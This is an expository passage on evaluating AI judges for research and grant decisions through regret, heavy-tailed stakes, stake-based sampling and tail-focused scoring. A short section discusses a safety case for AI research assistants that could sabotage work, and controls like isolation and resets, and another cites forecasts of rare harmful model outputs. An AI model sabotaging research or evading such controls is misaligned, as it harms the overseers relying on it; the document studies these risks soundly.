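When an organisation picks an overrated proposal, its loss depends on what it could have picked instead. Regret measures this loss as the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. Picking the slightly worse of two proposals causes little regret, while passing over a high-value outlier causes a great deal. Different decisions need different versions of regret.

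- Simple regret is the regret of a single choice.
- Regret@k applies when a judge chooses k candidates. It is the value of the best candidate in the pool minus the value of the best one chosen.
- Cumulative regret is the sum of the regrets over a series of decisions.
- The share of achievable value captured is the total value of the k chosen candidates divided by the total value of the best k.
- NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of order. It divides the value of the candidate in place j by log₂(j + 1), adds up the results for the first k places, and divides that sum by what a perfect order would score.

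Suppose a pool contains five candidates, A to E, worth 100, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units. The table compares three judges.

| Judge's order | Pairs in the right order | Simple regret | Regret@2 | Share of value captured, two chosen | NDCG@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D, E | 80% | 92 | 92 | 13% | 0.11 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 90% | 92 | 0 | 100% | 0.68 |
| A, E, D, C, B | 40% | 0 | 0 | 94% | 0.96 |

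The first judge orders twice as many pairs correctly as the third but loses most of the value, because both of its mistakes involve A. If each judge picked one candidate from each of ten pools like this, the first judge's cumulative regret would be 920 and the third's would be 0. If A were worth 10 instead of 100, the first judge's simple regret would be 2.

A funder who follows the second judge loses 92 units if there is money for only one grant, and nothing if there is money for two. The judge's NDCG@2 is still lower because it ranks A second, although the order makes no difference if the funder will pay for both.

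Regret@k counts only the best candidate chosen, which suits a search for one good design. The share of value captured is a better measure for a funder, who benefits from every grant. Some papers use "regret" to mean the share missed, including *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), which compares ways of predicting which pairs of AI models will work well together. One method ranked the best of 72 pairs first, but the 20 pairs it chose fell 12.7% short of the best possible set, compared with 2.1% for the paper's own method.

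NDCG needs a cutoff because its logarithm grows so slowly that, in a list of a million candidates, the top 1% of places get only about 1.6% of the weight. Wang (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that without a cutoff, the score approaches 1 for every ranking as the list grows.

Minimizing simple regret can also conflict with minimizing cumulative regret. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial, where every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers a loss, with tests of a face cream, where only the formula that goes on sale matters. They proved that the better a method's guarantee on cumulative regret, the worse its simple regret may have to be. A method that avoids losses during testing rarely tests options that look poor, so it gathers little information about them.

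### Predicting which experiments are worth running

AI research agents can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can pick the best experiments before they are run. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a description of a research setup and a proposed change to it, such as a new learning-rate schedule, and asked how much the change would improve the result. They had records of 2,653 experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. The experiments covered nine environments, each with its own starting model, data, budget and measure of success.

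To measure regret, they randomly divided the test experiments into pools of 16, had each method choose three from each pool, and repeated this 200 times. Giving the model records of past experiments from the same environment cut Regret@3 by 58% on average across five environments. Records from other environments cut it by 52% across five pretraining environments. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the first averages the five percentage reductions and the second is the reduction in average regret. Averaging the percentage reductions would make the second figure 48%.

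The mean Spearman rank correlation also rose, from 0.51 to 0.77 with records from the same environment and from 0.63 to 0.73 with records from other environments. An evaluator using only correlation would have reached the right conclusion about past records in general, but not about every method in every environment. The table shows the results for inference optimisation, where the aim was to make a model generate more tokens (pieces of text) per second.

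| Method | Mean absolute error, tokens per second | Spearman correlation | Regret@3, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with past records | 1.34 | 0.88 | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 13.19 | 0.54 | 3.60 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.18 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| Ridge regression | 12.73 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Random choice | – | – | 4.31 |

The nearest-neighbour method predicts the median gain of the most similar past experiments. Its average error was ten times that of Claude with records, yet its choices were better. This is probably because of the scoring rules, which counted a configuration as producing zero tokens per second if it made the model's output too poor. Missing one such failure caused a huge error. A method that predicts these failures can greatly reduce its average error and improve its correlation without getting any better at telling a good configuration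 from the best one.

In the Marin environment, one of the five used for pretraining, records from other environments raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.50, but regret also rose, from 0.00074 to 0.00079 bits per byte (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). This exception is almost certainly noise, because three training runs of the unchanged Marin model with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0034, about 70 times the change in regret. The rise in correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to +0.24.

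The gap in inference optimisation is harder to dismiss. Nearest neighbours did better by 0.91 tokens per second, and four runs of the unchanged system had a standard deviation of 0.56. Averaging over 200 random divisions removes little of the uncertainty, because every division reshuffles the same 98 candidates. The best candidate in a pool is one of the same ten about 85% of the time, so the result depends mainly on how each method rated about ten configurations. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for regret.

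Noise also makes the headline reductions in regret less certain. In each of the five pretraining environments with repeated reference runs, past records reduced regret by less than one standard deviation of those repeats. Still, regret fell in nine of the ten comparisons. If records made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that many reductions would occur about 1% of the time. The comparisons overlap somewhat, but a real benefit seems likely. In a simulated research programme of eight rounds, records from the same environment also raised the best gain found by 16%, and records from other environments raised it by 12%.

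Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found a larger conflict between average scores and regret when they tested whether language models could tell which unfinished training runs to continue. Each model saw the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. On six groups of pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 had a forecasting skill of 0.80 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.75, where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. Both models put 16% of pairs of runs in the wrong order. But a developer who continued only the top-rated run in each group would have lost 19.3% of the range between the best and worst results using Claude's ratings, and 1.0% using GPT-5.6 Sol's. Six groups are too few to say which model chooses better in general.

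Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 runs themselves, in six groups. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts from the curves and settings had a skill of 0.88, but following them led to more regret than continuing whichever run was ahead, a method with a skill of 0 by definition. A forecaster can score well by predicting the shape that all the curves share, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. Pairwise order was a better guide to regret than skill was. In each of the six historical datasets for which they report this comparison, models that put more pairs in the wrong order tended to have higher regret.

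The choice of ranking measure can even reverse the order of the methods. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, compared six methods for choosing among 43 image-classification models on 22 tasks. The methods that identified more of the true top five tended to choose worse models, with a rank correlation of −0.83. That figure is fragile because it comes from only six methods, and the researchers had designed two of them to minimise regret. The conflict was less common on individual tasks, where the method with the better top-five score made the worse choice in 26% of comparisons, with an average loss of 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

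To compare regret across tasks, researchers often divide it by the range of values in the pool, but one very poor candidate can then make every other choice look good. In the pool of five, the first judge's regret of 92 is 94% of the range. Adding a sixth candidate worth −900 reduces that to 9%, although the regret is still 92. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by leaving unusually poor candidates out of the range, which brings the figure back to 94%.

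### When an average is enough

An average is good enough when no single decision matters much and people can correct mistakes quickly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this precise in 2021, in a condition that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply to AI systems that do research. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can lose, k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is right, a system that keeps learning should lose no more in total, compared with one that does what its developers want, than an amount of the order of

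ρ × k × √T.

Because of the square root, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as the number of decisions grows. With T = 10,000, k = 1 and ρ = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the bound on the total loss is 100, or 1% of the 10,000 units at stake. With ρ = 1,000, it is 100,000. If one decision has a stake of 1,000 and all the others have a stake of 1, only about 11,000 units are at stake, so the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the most the system could lose. If 1% of decisions have a stake of 1,000, as in the funding example, the system could lose 91% of the total without exceeding the bound. Lowering the bound to 1% of the total would take about 83 million decisions.

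Slow feedback weakens the bound just as much. A funder that assesses 1,000 proposals a year and waits five years for results has a k of 5,000. Even if every stake is 1, the bound for 10,000 decisions is 500,000, fifty times the total at stake. Research funding can therefore fail to meet the condition even when the stakes have no heavy tail.

Heavy-tailed noise in the feedback also weakens the guarantee on regret. Liu (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, showed that when the noise has infinite variance, the best possible guarantee grows with T^(1/p) instead of √T, where p is between 1 and 2 and is lower for heavier tails. For 10,000 decisions, again ignoring constants, the bound is 100 when p = 2, 464 when p = 1.5 and about 2,800 when p = 1.16. These guarantees apply to convex problems, in which learning can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't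 a convex problem, so there the bound is a reasonable expectation and not a theorem.

Buhl and colleagues consider an AI system inside an AI company that runs experiments and helps staff prioritise research directions. If the training signal is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, they add ρ × ε × T to the bound, and this term doesn't shrink relative to the number of decisions. They argue that the stakes can be low if the company runs the system in an isolated data centre, resets it regularly and accepts a research paper only after repeated checks. They accept that the argument fails when a few errors could cause great harm. But they are mainly concerned with sabotage, and these precautions would do little about an honest mistake in prioritising. A recommendation to drop the one research direction that would have worked could lose a great deal of value even though it looks harmless.

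For a judge that doesn't learn, *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives a simpler bound. Suppose the judge estimates the expected loss from each candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the organisation accepts the share q with the lowest estimates. The average loss per accepted candidate is then higher than the lowest achievable by at most

average error of the estimates / q.

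With an average error of 0.01, the excess is at most 0.02 if the organisation accepts half the candidates and at most 0.1 if it accepts a tenth. If it accepts one in a hundred, the bound is 1, the worst possible result. An average error of 0.01 is therefore reassuring when a judge removes the weakest half of a pool, but it guarantees nothing when the judge picks the top 1%.

### When a closer look pays for itself

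If an average isn't enough, an organisation can use the AI to decide which candidates deserve a closer look. Suppose a candidate has a probability p of being valuable, in which case it would add V units more than whatever would otherwise take its place. A closer look costs c and shows whether the candidate is valuable. Rejecting it without looking gains nothing, while looking gains p × V − c on average. The AI should therefore pass the candidate on if

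p × V > c, or equivalently p > c/V.

In the funding example, a great proposal adds 999 units. If a closer look costs 1 unit, the AI should forward every proposal with more than about a 0.1% chance of being great. Since 1% of all proposals are great, it should reject only those it considers at most about a tenth as likely to be great as the average proposal. At the threshold there are about 999 ordinary proposals for each great one, so the first stage needs high recall and can accept very low precision. Assistant B flagged 98 more proposals than Assistant A and found seven more great ones, so the extra looks are worthwhile unless each costs more than about 71 units.

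Wang and colleagues report costs that show how the rule could work for experiments. Scoring 16 candidates with Claude Opus 5 cost about $6.30, and a typical experiment cost about $127 in computing time. If a useful result is worth $12,700, it pays to run any experiment with more than a 1% chance of producing one, but if it is worth $1,270, the chance has to exceed 10%.

An organisation can use the same reasoning to choose which of the AI's decisions people should review. A review is worthwhile when the probability of an error times the stake exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. Suppose that time is worth 1 unit. A decision with a 1% chance of error and a stake of 1,000 has an expected loss of 10, so someone should review it. A decision with a 30% chance of error and a stake of 1 has an expected loss of 0.3, so nobody needs to. Many organisations would review the second decision instead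 of the first, because they send people the cases in which the AI is least confident.

The rule needs good estimates of p and V, and when value is heavy-tailed it is sensitive to small probabilities. A proposal that promises a million units passes the threshold at a probability of one in a million, which no judge can reliably distinguish from one in a billion. An organisation that took such promises at face value would spend its whole review budget on the most exaggerated ones. An organisation with a limited budget should rank candidates by p × V/c and discount the claims it is least able to check.

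Overconfident estimates can make a close choice look clear, as a test by Zhao and colleagues shows. They planned to keep three of the twelve runs in each group, but if the third and fourth were predicted to finish very close together, they would extend all twelve to the halfway point before choosing. Using the current standings as the prediction triggered this extension in all six groups. That removed all the regret and used 62.5% of the computing needed to finish every run, instead of 40%. The language models' forecasts triggered the extension in at most two groups because they predicted larger gaps between the runs.

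### Rejected options and luck

Calculating regret requires knowing what the rejected options were worth. Wang and colleagues knew these values because they had run every experiment in their test sets, including the bad ones. A funder that chose B and C from the pool of five would learn that they were worth 8 and 6, but not that it had lost 92 units by rejecting A. It could learn some of the missing outcomes by funding a few rejected proposals chosen by lottery.

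Regret can also reflect bad luck, since it usually compares the choice with the best value measured afterwards, which may have been impossible to foresee. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this by defining regret in terms of each option's expected payoff, but evaluators often have only one measured outcome per option. Suppose 16 experiments have the same true value and the measurements vary with a standard deviation of σ. If a judge picks three experiments in advance, the best of all 16 measurements will exceed the best of those three by 0.92σ on average, so even a perfect judge would show regret. In one of the environments that Wang and colleagues tested, which involved training a model on mathematics, repeat runs had a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points. Luck alone could therefore produce a regret of about 0.54 points, more than the 0.29 that they measured for Claude with past records.

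Both problems are smaller when an organisation only needs to know which of two judges is better. The best option in the pool is the same for both, so its value cancels out when one judge's regret is subtracted from the other's, leaving only the difference in value between the candidates they chose. The organisation therefore needs outcomes only for candidates that at least one judge selected, and doesn't need to know how close either judge came to the best possible choice.

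## Measuring performance on rare decisions from small samples

Regret gives a large mistake its full weight, but only if the test includes a decision where one was possible. TASTE, a benchmark of how well AI systems choose between proposals for AI safety research, has 92 pairs. If one decision in 100 matters, a random test of that size has a 40% chance (0.99^92) of containing none that do. An evaluator needs about 300 random decisions for a 95% chance of including even one that matters, and a single case isn't enough to learn how often the judge gets such decisions right.

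Weighting the results by value makes the score noisier and doesn't supply the missing cases. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the funding example, with ten proposals worth 1,000 units each and 990 worth 1, the effective size is about 12, so a value-weighted score on all 1,000 proposals is about as uncertain as an unweighted score on 12.

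### Why more data helps so slowly

With thin-tailed data, the error of a sample mean shrinks like n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. With a Pareto tail whose index α is between 1 and 2, the largest single value dominates the error. The largest of n values is typically about m × n^(1/α), where m is the smallest possible value. Dividing by n gives its effect on the mean, so the error shrinks only like

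n^−(1 − 1/α).

| Tail index α | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 1.16 | n^(−0.14) | about 150 times |

Using a more robust average doesn't improve this rate. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes the median-of-means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. It is less likely than the plain mean to be far off, but its error shrinks no faster, and Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no estimator can do essentially better for every distribution with a tail this heavy. An evaluator who assumes that the data follow an exact Pareto distribution can do better by estimating α and calculating the mean from it, but the result then depends on that assumption.

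Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates that an 80/20 Pareto distribution (α of about 1.14) requires over a billion more observations than a normal distribution for an equally stable mean. The rate above gives a much lower figure, about a million observations to match 30 from a normal distribution, but that is still more outcomes than any funder has.

### Sampling by stake

An evaluator who can't get more data can choose more carefully which decisions to check. Suppose an AI system has made 10,000 decisions, and the evaluator can pay experts to check 200 of them. One hundred decisions have a stake of 1,000 units each, and the other 9,900 have a stake of 1 unit each. The evaluator doesn't know that the AI got 20 of the high-stake decisions and 495 of the others wrong, which lost 20,000 + 495 = 20,495 units.

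A random sample of 200 contains about two high-stakes decisions. It has a 67% chance of including none of the 20 costly errors, in which case the evaluator would estimate the total loss at around 500 units. If it includes one, that error is weighted to represent 50 decisions (10,000/200), and the estimate rises to about 50,500. The estimates are right on average, but no single estimate is close to the true loss.

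Sampling by stake takes four steps.

1. Sort the decisions by estimated stake before checking any of them.
2. Check all 100 high-stake decisions and a random 100 of the rest.
3. Divide each error by its chance of selection. A high-stake error counts once, and an ordinary error counts 99 times, because the experts checked one ordinary decision in 99.
4. Multiply by the stakes and add up.

The experts find 20 high-stake errors and, on average, five ordinary ones, so the estimate averages 20 × 1,000 + 5 × 99 × 1 = 20,495. Its standard error is about 215 units, compared with about 31,000 for the random sample. The third step is also essential for estimating the error rate. Without it, the AI would appear to be wrong 12.5% of the time (25 errors in 200), when its true error rate is 5.15%.

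When stakes vary continuously, the evaluator can sample each decision with a probability proportional to its stake. The unweighted error rate in the sample then estimates the share of the total stake that the AI lost. With 200 labels, the standard error of that estimate is at most 3.5 percentage points, however heavy the tail. This is a form of importance sampling, which *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) applies to monitoring classifiers when labels are scarce.

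### Labels near the cutoff

If an organisation only needs to know which candidates belong in the top k, it can concentrate its checks on those near the cutoff. A funder with money for 100 grants learns little from checking a proposal that is almost certain to rank first or last, since the result won't change who gets a grant.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, but used it to choose which pairs an AI judge should compare, not which ones experts should label. The judge had to find the five fully correct answers in a pool of 30. After each verdict, the rule picked the pair whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty about which answers were in the top five. It worked better than spreading comparisons evenly or using a standard design meant to learn about every answer. But when the judge could give different verdicts on the same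 pair, as real judges do, the rule was no better than established methods for the same problem.

Checking near the cutoff is also a poor way to find very valuable candidates that the judge has badly underrated. It mostly leads to swaps like replacing the 100th proposal with the 101st, which usually gain very little. In the funding example, Assistant A flagged two great proposals and left the other eight scattered at random among the rest. If an expert checked the 100 proposals ranked from 51st to 150th, they would find 0.8 of those eight on average.

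### Planting known winners

A funder may have too few great proposals in a year to measure how well the judge finds them. It can add past proposals that later turned out to be great and count how many the judge flags. Suppose it adds 100 of these past winners to 1,000 current proposals, and the judge flags 80 of the winners and 50 of the current proposals. The judge's recall is 80%. Its precision in this test is 80/130, or 62%, but that figure doesn't apply to normal use because it depends on how many winners the funder added. The judge flags 5% of current proposals, so if 1% of real proposals are great, its precision in normal use is 1% × 80%/5% = 16%. The Bayes enrichment factor in drug screening is based on the same reasoning.

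Leakage from the judge's training data can inflate its score, as in tests on famous papers. Suppose the judge recognises half of the planted winners and flags all of those, but flags only 60% of the rest. Its measured recall is 80%, but its recall on new proposals is 60%. The most famous successes are the most likely to appear in a language model's training data, so leakage inflates the score most where the most value is at stake.

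Weather researchers have the same problem, because AI weather models learn from archives of past weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with it by testing three AI models on 2022, a year that none of them had seen in training. Research funders can't easily do the same, because a proposal recent enough to be missing from the training data is often too recent for anyone to know whether it led to a major success. Funders can remove names, reword the proposals and discard any that the model can still identify, but a model may have learned an idea in training without being able to identify its source.

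### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values, offers a way to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict how badly a language model might behave over many more queries than its developer can test.

A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it didn't produce one in the test. The method estimates this probability, p, for each test query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the worst query in a much larger set.

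If the probability of a harmful answer on the worst query is written as 10^(−k), k shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−4) and the worst in 1,000 has 10^(−3), k has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should fall by another quarter to 2.25 for the worst in 10,000, and again to about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%.

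Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a lognormal distribution to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. This supports fitting the tail separately, because the distribution of typical queries predicted the extremes poorly.

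However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A developer can't tell in advance whether its forecast is one of these. The forecasts were more useful for choosing between options. When Jones and colleagues used them to decide which of two models should generate the remaining attack queries, they made the better choice 63% of the time overall, and 79% when the options differed more than a hundredfold.

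The method assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt, and that the test is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models answer billions. A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), found such extrapolation reliable on 7,725 harmful queries, but over a much shorter range, since it used 30% of the queries to predict the other 70%.

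An evaluator could apply the same idea to losses from research decisions. If one decision in 100 loses more than 10 units and one in 1,000 loses more than 50, a Pareto tail implies that one in 100,000 loses more than 1,250. But extrapolation can't reveal a kind of failure that occurs only at values more extreme than those in the sample. The artefacts in large docking screens made up about one molecule in 100,000, so a curve fitted to the top scores of a few thousand molecules would have shown no sign of them.

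### The forecaster's dilemma

Although the rare cases matter most, scoring forecasts only on the ones that happen rewards people who always predict extremes, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed.

One simulation drew 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One third of the variance was predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it exactly. The "extremist" knew it too, but always added 2.5 to it.

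| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist, a forecaster who exaggerates, is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Those outcomes are partly due to unpredictable luck, so honest forecasts of them are nearly always too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who know they will be judged only after a disaster therefore have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks their false alarms. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but research outcomes are not.

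Giving extreme outcomes extra weight causes the same trouble as scoring them alone. Suppose a proposal has a 1% chance of being great, and an evaluator uses the Brier score but counts great outcomes 99 times as heavily as ordinary ones. The forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a chance of

(0.01 × 99)/(0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1) = 50%.

Weighting each decision by its stake is safe if the evaluator fixes the stake beforehand, because the weight then doesn't depend on the outcome. A judge can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, because recall counts only true hits. The share of value captured avoids this problem because the number of grants is fixed, so every false alarm uses one up.

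Biegert and colleagues found the dilemma in real weather forecasts. They compared the three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European weather centre, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. When they scored only the records that occurred, HRES was generally the best. When they used a score that also counted false alarms, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer range. HRES missed 47% of heat records, while the AI model Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES predicted never happened, compared with 29% for Aurora.

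The second score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. This favours AI models that avoid extreme predictions because their training penalises large errors. Biegert and colleagues measured how well the models distinguished extreme cases from ordinary ones separately from how often they predicted extremes. All four distinguished extreme cases roughly equally well, and the ranking depended mainly on how often each model predicted a record. The AI models tested were also older ones that give a single prediction. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models which forecast a range of outcomes beat the physics-based ones on record heat.

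### Scores that focus on the tail

An honest tail score has to count false alarms and still ignore what happens among ordinary outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, does both. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole forecast distribution. For each possible value z, it takes the forecast probability F(z) that the outcome will be z or less, subtracts 1 if the outcome y really was z or less and 0 if not, and squares the result. The weighted version multiplies this by a weight w(z) before adding up over all z:

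score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

If the weight is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, only the forecast for values above r affects the score. Honest forecasts still have the best expected score because the weight depends on z, not on the outcome. The score also covers every level above the threshold, which answers Taleb's objection, in his dispute with Tetlock, that yes-or-no forecasts don't account for the size of events.

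Suppose a proposal has a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 units and a 99% chance of being worth 1, and the threshold is 100. Lower scores are better.

| Stated chance of a great proposal | Score if it is ordinary | Score if it is great | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 900 | 9.00 |
| 1% (honest) | 0.09 | 882 | 8.91 |
| 100% | 900 | 0 | 891 |

Scoring forecasters only on great proposals favors the one who always says 100%. Averaging scores over all proposals correctly ranks that forecaster last, but it barely separates the honest forecaster from one who always says 0%. It would take about 1,600 proposals for the expected difference of 0.09 between those two to reach two standard errors.

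Lerch and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. When about five outcomes fell in the region of interest, tail-weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the correct forecast, and an ordinary logarithmic score was often better because it used all the data. A tail-weighted score also cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so *Beyond the record* (2026), which uses one for record-breaking weather, reports the ordinary CRPS as well.

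Even with a score that rewards honest estimates, the evaluator has to decide which mistakes are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often a small language model produces a particular output, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One established measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so a method that tended to overestimate could score better. When both kinds of error were penalised about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own, less biased method did better on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. An organisation looking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate,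 while one with few people to investigate alarms might prefer the less biased method.

### What no average score can detect

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two forecasts can have almost identical expected scores even if their tails are completely different. This applies to every score that rewards honest forecasts, including the threshold-weighted CRPS.

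The proof mixes a small amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose the true distribution is Pareto with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, and a forecaster replaces 0.1% of it with a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1. At large enough values, the heavier part dominates however small it is, so the forecast has a tail index of 1.1. The forecast gives values above 1,000 about 500 times their true probability. Yet its expected CRPS is only about one part in a million worse than that of the true distribution, and no realistic sample would show a difference that small.

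Brehmer and Strokorb note that people rarely need the tail index itself and usually want something less extreme, such as a high percentile or the average of the largest losses. Scoring can assess those quantities. But someone who extrapolates from a forecast to much rarer events is relying on the part of it that can't be checked by scoring.

Evaluators can also check the tail directly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) defines forecasts as calibrated in the tail when outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and the amounts by which they exceed it match the forecast distribution. A forecaster who says that each of 1,000 proposals is certain to be great fails this test if only ten are. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that a forecast can be calibrated overall but not in the tail, or the reverse,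 and proposes adding a penalty for tail errors during training. Calibration isn't enough for choosing projects, though, because a forecaster who gives each of those 1,000 proposals a 1% chance of being great is calibrated on how often great ones occur but can't help anyone pick them.

### Expected shortfall

Bank regulators already use a measure of the largest losses. Banks long relied on value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed only a given fraction of the time, such as 1%. It doesn't measure the size of the losses beyond that point. Expected shortfall is the average of those losses. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value-at-risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level in its rules on capital for market risk.

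For normally distributed losses, 99% value at risk and the measure that replaced it, 97.5% expected shortfall, are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For a Pareto tail, expected shortfall is 26% higher when α = 2 and 63% higher when α = 1.5, so banks whose losses have heavier tails must hold more capital under the new measure.

The same change can reverse a comparison of AI judges. In the funding example, suppose that misjudging a great proposal loses 1,000 units and misjudging an ordinary one loses 1. Assistant A is wrong on only 0.8% of proposals, so its value-at-risk at the 99% level is 0, while Assistant B's is 1. A is safer by that measure, but its average loss over the worst 1% of decisions is 800 units, compared with about 101 for B.

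No score for expected shortfall alone always gives honest forecasters the best expected result. Brehmer and Strokorb explain that this technical problem disappears if forecasters also state value-at-risk and the evaluator scores the two together. A more serious problem for research organisations is that expected shortfall depends entirely on the worst few cases. With 200 randomly chosen decisions, expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is calculated from only five, so the evaluator still has to sample by stake.

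### When the judge misjudges the stakes

Sampling by stake requires someone to estimate the stakes before the experts check the decisions. An organisation with thousands of decisions may use the AI to make those estimates, but an AI that undervalues a proposal will probably also underestimate the stakes of the decision about it.

Suppose ten of the 20 costly errors among the 10,000 decisions were in decisions that looked ordinary. The evaluator checks the 90 decisions that look important, finds ten errors, and spends the other 110 labels on a random sample of the remaining 9,910. This sample has an 89% chance of containing none of the ten hidden errors. If it contains none, the evaluator would estimate the loss at about 10,500 units, half the true figure, and the estimate would look precise. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden error, the experts would have to check about 2,600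 of the apparently ordinary decisions.

An easier approach is to get stake estimates from several sources, such as outside experts and a different model, and check every decision that any of them rates as important. This helps to the extent that the sources miss different important decisions. The evaluator should also keep labeling some randomly chosen decisions, since only these are chosen without relying on anyone's judgment of what matters.

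Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't help separate quality from bias, as Xu and colleagues proved for judges that compare candidates in pairs. Suppose a judge favors longer proposals. The apparent quality of a proposal is then θ + c × x, where θ is its true quality, x its length and c the strength of the bias. Adding δ × x to every θ and subtracting δ from c leaves the apparent quality unchanged, and so the probability of every verdict. The comparisons therefore can't show whether long proposals win because they are better or because the judge favors length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons carried no information about which was true, even in sets 26 times as large as the smallest.

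Xu and colleagues found two ways to handle a suspected bias in a judge's rankings. The first is to obtain some trusted labels and correct for the bias only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the original does. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials at each sample size, but even with 40 labels, only 59% of the useful corrections passed. The second is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any difference in its verdict must come from the length. A funder could test estimates of a proposal's stakes in the same way, by giving the judge the proposal with and without confident claims about its impact. Any change in the estimate would measure the influence of that wording, and the funder wouldn't need to know what the proposal is really worth.

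## Grant review by people and by AI

Funders have to guess at a proposal's stakes whether or not they use AI, and some deliberately back proposals that will probably fail. Holden Karnofsky argued for this in *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, and make up for many failures. A grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder that cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the first.

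Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky argued that most such successes had no strong evidence behind them at the start. A funder looking for more of them therefore shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts.

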